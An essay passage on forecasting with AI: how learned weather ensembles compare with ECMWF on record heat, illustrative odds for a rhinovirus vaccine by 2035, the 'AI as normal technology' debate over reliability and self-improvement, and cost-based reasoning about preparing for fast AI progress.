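On one reasonable test, learned models have already outperformed physics-based ones. The physics-based HRES did best in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but that comparison included only models that give a single forecast. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) instead compared ensembles, using forecasts for 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast.

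Their main measure was the *Brier score*, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability of a record, and *o* is 1 if the record happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it does not, so lower is better, and false alarms count as well as misses. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction brought ECMWF's misses down to about the same level, but its Brier score improved by only 14%.

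The result depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's own analyses. When they used the ERA5 reanalysis instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Only about half of the records in ERA5 were also records in the analyses. When measurements from 5,778 weather stations were used, the learned models did better again, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days.

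The scoring rule matters too. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues returned to single forecasts and graded them in several ways. HRES generally did best when they looked only at places and times where a record had fallen. The learned models did better at longer range on a score that also counted false alarms and weighted them more heavily than misses. Zhang also worked on the earlier study. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast and Fuxi give the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings once each model's habitual errors are corrected.

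A forecast for 2028 therefore needs a specific test. One version is that by 31 December 2028, a published study will show that a learned ensemble predicted record heat three days ahead better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the same years. The study would have to cover at least two full years and compare the ensembles' Brier scores, measured against weather station observations. This tests reliability, because the score averages over many forecasts. Any remaining shortfall would come from the learned model, because three days is well within the limit of what anyone can predict. Existing studies don't provide a real trend to extend, because they used different years, models and scores.

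For the base rate, suppose that 70% of first reports that a new forecasting method beats an old one hold up in later years, which gives odds of 7 to 3. That figure, like the others in this forecast, is only illustrative. Suppose also that the station results were three times as likely with a real lead as with one that came from the choice of dataset. The odds rise to 7 to 1, or about 88%. Learned models will probably improve by 2028, but ECMWF has also made its ensemble's grid finer since 2022, so the adjustments for these two changes can roughly cancel out. If there is a 90% chance that somebody publishes a suitable study in time, the forecast is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 79%.

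Physics World reports that the team behind the original finding is now testing ensemble models in the same way, and the result is more likely than any other to change the forecast. Suppose the physics-based ensemble comes out ahead, and that this is seven times as likely if the learned models' lead is not real as if it is. The odds that the lead is real would then fall from 7:1 to 1:1, and the forecast would fall to 45%.

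Someone might instead ask whether a learned model's single forecast will beat HRES where and when records are broken. A reasonable probability might be only 35%, because training on squared error makes single forecasts too mild and developers have turned to ensembles. Two people who agree about everything to do with the weather could therefore give 79% and 35% for "record heat by 2028" because they are answering different questions.

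### Will regulators approve a rhinovirus vaccine by 2035?

One possible claim is that regulators in the United States, the European Union or Britain will have approved a rhinovirus vaccine for any group of patients by 31 December 2035. Approval happens outside the laboratory, and most of the obstacles to it lie outside the AI system. No trend can be extrapolated to predict it, so the forecast has to be based on the stages that remain before approval.

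The table gives an illustrative chance that APL-10456, the vaccine Apollo Therapeutics plans to test in COPD patients from 2027, will pass each remaining stage if it has passed the earlier ones. The last column shows these chances if much better AI systems become available next year.

| What still has to happen | Chance now | Chance with much better AI |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine shows a benefit in phase 2 | 30% | 33% |
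| Phase 3 confirms it | 55% | 57% |
| A regulator approves it | 90% | 90% |
| All of this is finished by the end of 2035 | 60% | 65% |
| All four (multiplied) | 9% | 11% |

Better AI adds only about two percentage points. It might help with planning and running the trials, but the vaccine already exists, and AI can't change whether T cells can protect a COPD patient's lungs. Even if AI made it certain that the trials would finish on time, the product of the probabilities would rise only to 15%.

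A better AI might also design a better vaccine, but at today's pace, one designed in 2028 would probably still be in trials at the 2035 deadline. If all other candidates together have a 4% chance of approval by then, the total chance today is about 13%. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that a very effective drug could go through trials in about a year should raise the 4% a lot. That person and a sceptic could agree on every other number and still disagree about this one. If the deadline were 2045, AI would matter much more on either view.

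The most informative result will be the first one from COPD patients. If the vaccine passes phase 2, its chance rises from 9% to about 30%. If it fails, the forecast falls to the 4% chance for the other candidates. No benchmark score published in the meantime should change the forecast nearly as much.

### Normal technology and its opponents

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of it and that its effects will arrive over decades, not that it is unimportant. They argue that better AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into products, and that the products have little effect until organisations change how they work. Factory owners similarly gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors.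 The large gains came around 40 years later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety makes this slower still where errors are costly. Epic's program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, although this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now old, but it still matters whether people have only tried a tool or regularly work with it.

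In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan puts more weight on reliability. An agent that is right 70% of the time may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for work that nobody checks. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team measured how consistent agents were, how well they handled small changes to a task, whether they could identify if they had succeeded, and how much damage their failures did. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

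METR's figures are more encouraging. Its time horizons at 80% success have grown about as fast as those at 50%, so models have become more dependable at tasks of a given length. Both findings can be true, because METR does not measure whether a model notices its own mistakes. CFG argues that AI's potential impact should be judged by its strongest abilities, because people can choose to use it for what it does best. That reasoning works for predicting protein shapes, but an employer handing over a whole job also has to deal with the parts that AI does badly.

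The most direct opposition comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It rejects, among other claims, the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on its progress. People who expect fast progress usually base their case on AI that improves AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's engineers moving from writing everything by hand to using agents that write and edit code on their own, and considers what would happen if AI could build its own successors. Such systems might become more reliable much faster than their predecessors did, and they could also build the products that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take years.

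Narayanan claims only that his framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. But he expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with qualities a computer can check, such as speed, and not with creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He adds that medical trials would still need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and treats all of them as plausible. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, leaving systems that do hours-long tasks but need a lot of supervision. It could slow down, giving people useful assistants. It could continue at its recent pace, so that AI does many month-long professional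 tasks on a computer. Or it could accelerate until AI matches people at nearly all mental work.

A range that wide reflects the uncertainty, but it gives readers little help in choosing a plan. It has also become dated since February. Bengio and colleagues noted that if the trend in 80% time horizons continued, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027. By Naam's figure, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours in early 2026. The scenario in which progress stalls after 2025 now needs a later starting date, although a stall could still begin next year.

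The two sides make different predictions that anyone can check over the next few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, reliability on repeated tasks will keep rising slowly, and any speed-up in AI research will show mainly in work that a computer can check. Companies will keep paying people to review AI output, and drug trials will take about as long as they do now. If their opponents are right, models will also improve quickly at work that needs judgement, and organisations will stop checking much of that work within a year or two of a model becoming good enough at it.

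So far the evidence is mixed. METR found both faster progress inside Anthropic and poor results on tasks that need judgement. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, people left more of the checking to AI within months. That is faster than the normal-technology view would suggest, but software companies are among the quickest to adopt AI.

### What mistakes cost

Deciding what to do takes more than a good probability, because one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other. According to Biegert and colleagues, for every 100 heat records in 2022, HRES missed about 47 and raised about 99 false alarms, while the learned model Aurora missed about 73 but raised only about 11. If a miss does *m* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 47*m* + 99 for HRES and 73*m* + 11 for Aurora, and these are equal when *m* is about 3.4. A city where a missed heatwave can kill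 people should therefore prefer HRES, while a company that loses about as much from a needless shutdown as from an unexpected hot day should prefer Aurora.

The same reasoning applies to plans for AI itself. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. As an illustration, suppose a government can prepare for this by spending 10 units. If progress does speed up, an unprepared country loses 100 units and a prepared one loses 30, plus the 10 it already spent.

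| | Progress speeds up this much | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a high estimate and prepare | 40 | 10 |
| Act on a low estimate and carry on | 100 | 0 |

At a probability of 20%, the expected cost of preparing is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, and the expected cost of carrying on is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The government should prepare, even though it expects with 80% confidence that the preparation will turn out to be unnecessary. At 8%, preparing costs 12.4 and carrying on costs 8, so it should not. In general, preparation is worthwhile when

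*p* > *C* / *R*

where *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is what the preparation costs, and *R* is how much harm it prevents if the event happens. Here the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%.

Overestimates also cause harm, as Hinton's would have if medical schools had taken his advice. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

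Critics can object that this arithmetic justifies alarm on very weak evidence. If someone claims the harm would be a thousand times greater, the threshold falls from one in seven to one in 7,000. Nobody can tell whether an event without precedent has a chance of one in 7,000 or one in 70,000, so whoever imagines the worst disaster wins the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A fair calculation has to count that harm against the measures.

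Cheap and reversible preparation avoids most of this problem. Suppose one measure costs 1 unit and prevents 20 units of harm, while a drastic one costs 50 and prevents 90. The cheap measure is worthwhile above a probability of 5% and the drastic one only above about 56%. At both 8% and 20%, the government should take the cheap measure and reject the drastic one, so the superforecasters and the AI experts can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. Cheap measures might include a public register of AI accidents, or regular practice at running a hospital when its software fails. If fast progress never comes, the government can stop paying for them.

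Better measurement is also a way to prepare. In the table, a government that knew in advance whether progress would speed up would prepare only when it had to, and its expected cost at 20% would fall from 16 to 8. No study can provide that certainty, but even a partial answer could be worth a lot compared with the price of a good trial or survey. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, along with *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb shocks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

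Part of the objection still holds, because governments need probabilities to choose among cheap measures. A hundred such measures against a hundred unlikely disasters cost as much as one serious loss. Cheap measures may also be too weak if AI improves faster than institutions can respond, which is why the AI Futures Project rejects the advice to put off preparing for risks that are not yet immediate. A government that shares this worry could decide now which test results would lead it to take stronger measures, and prepare those measures in advance.
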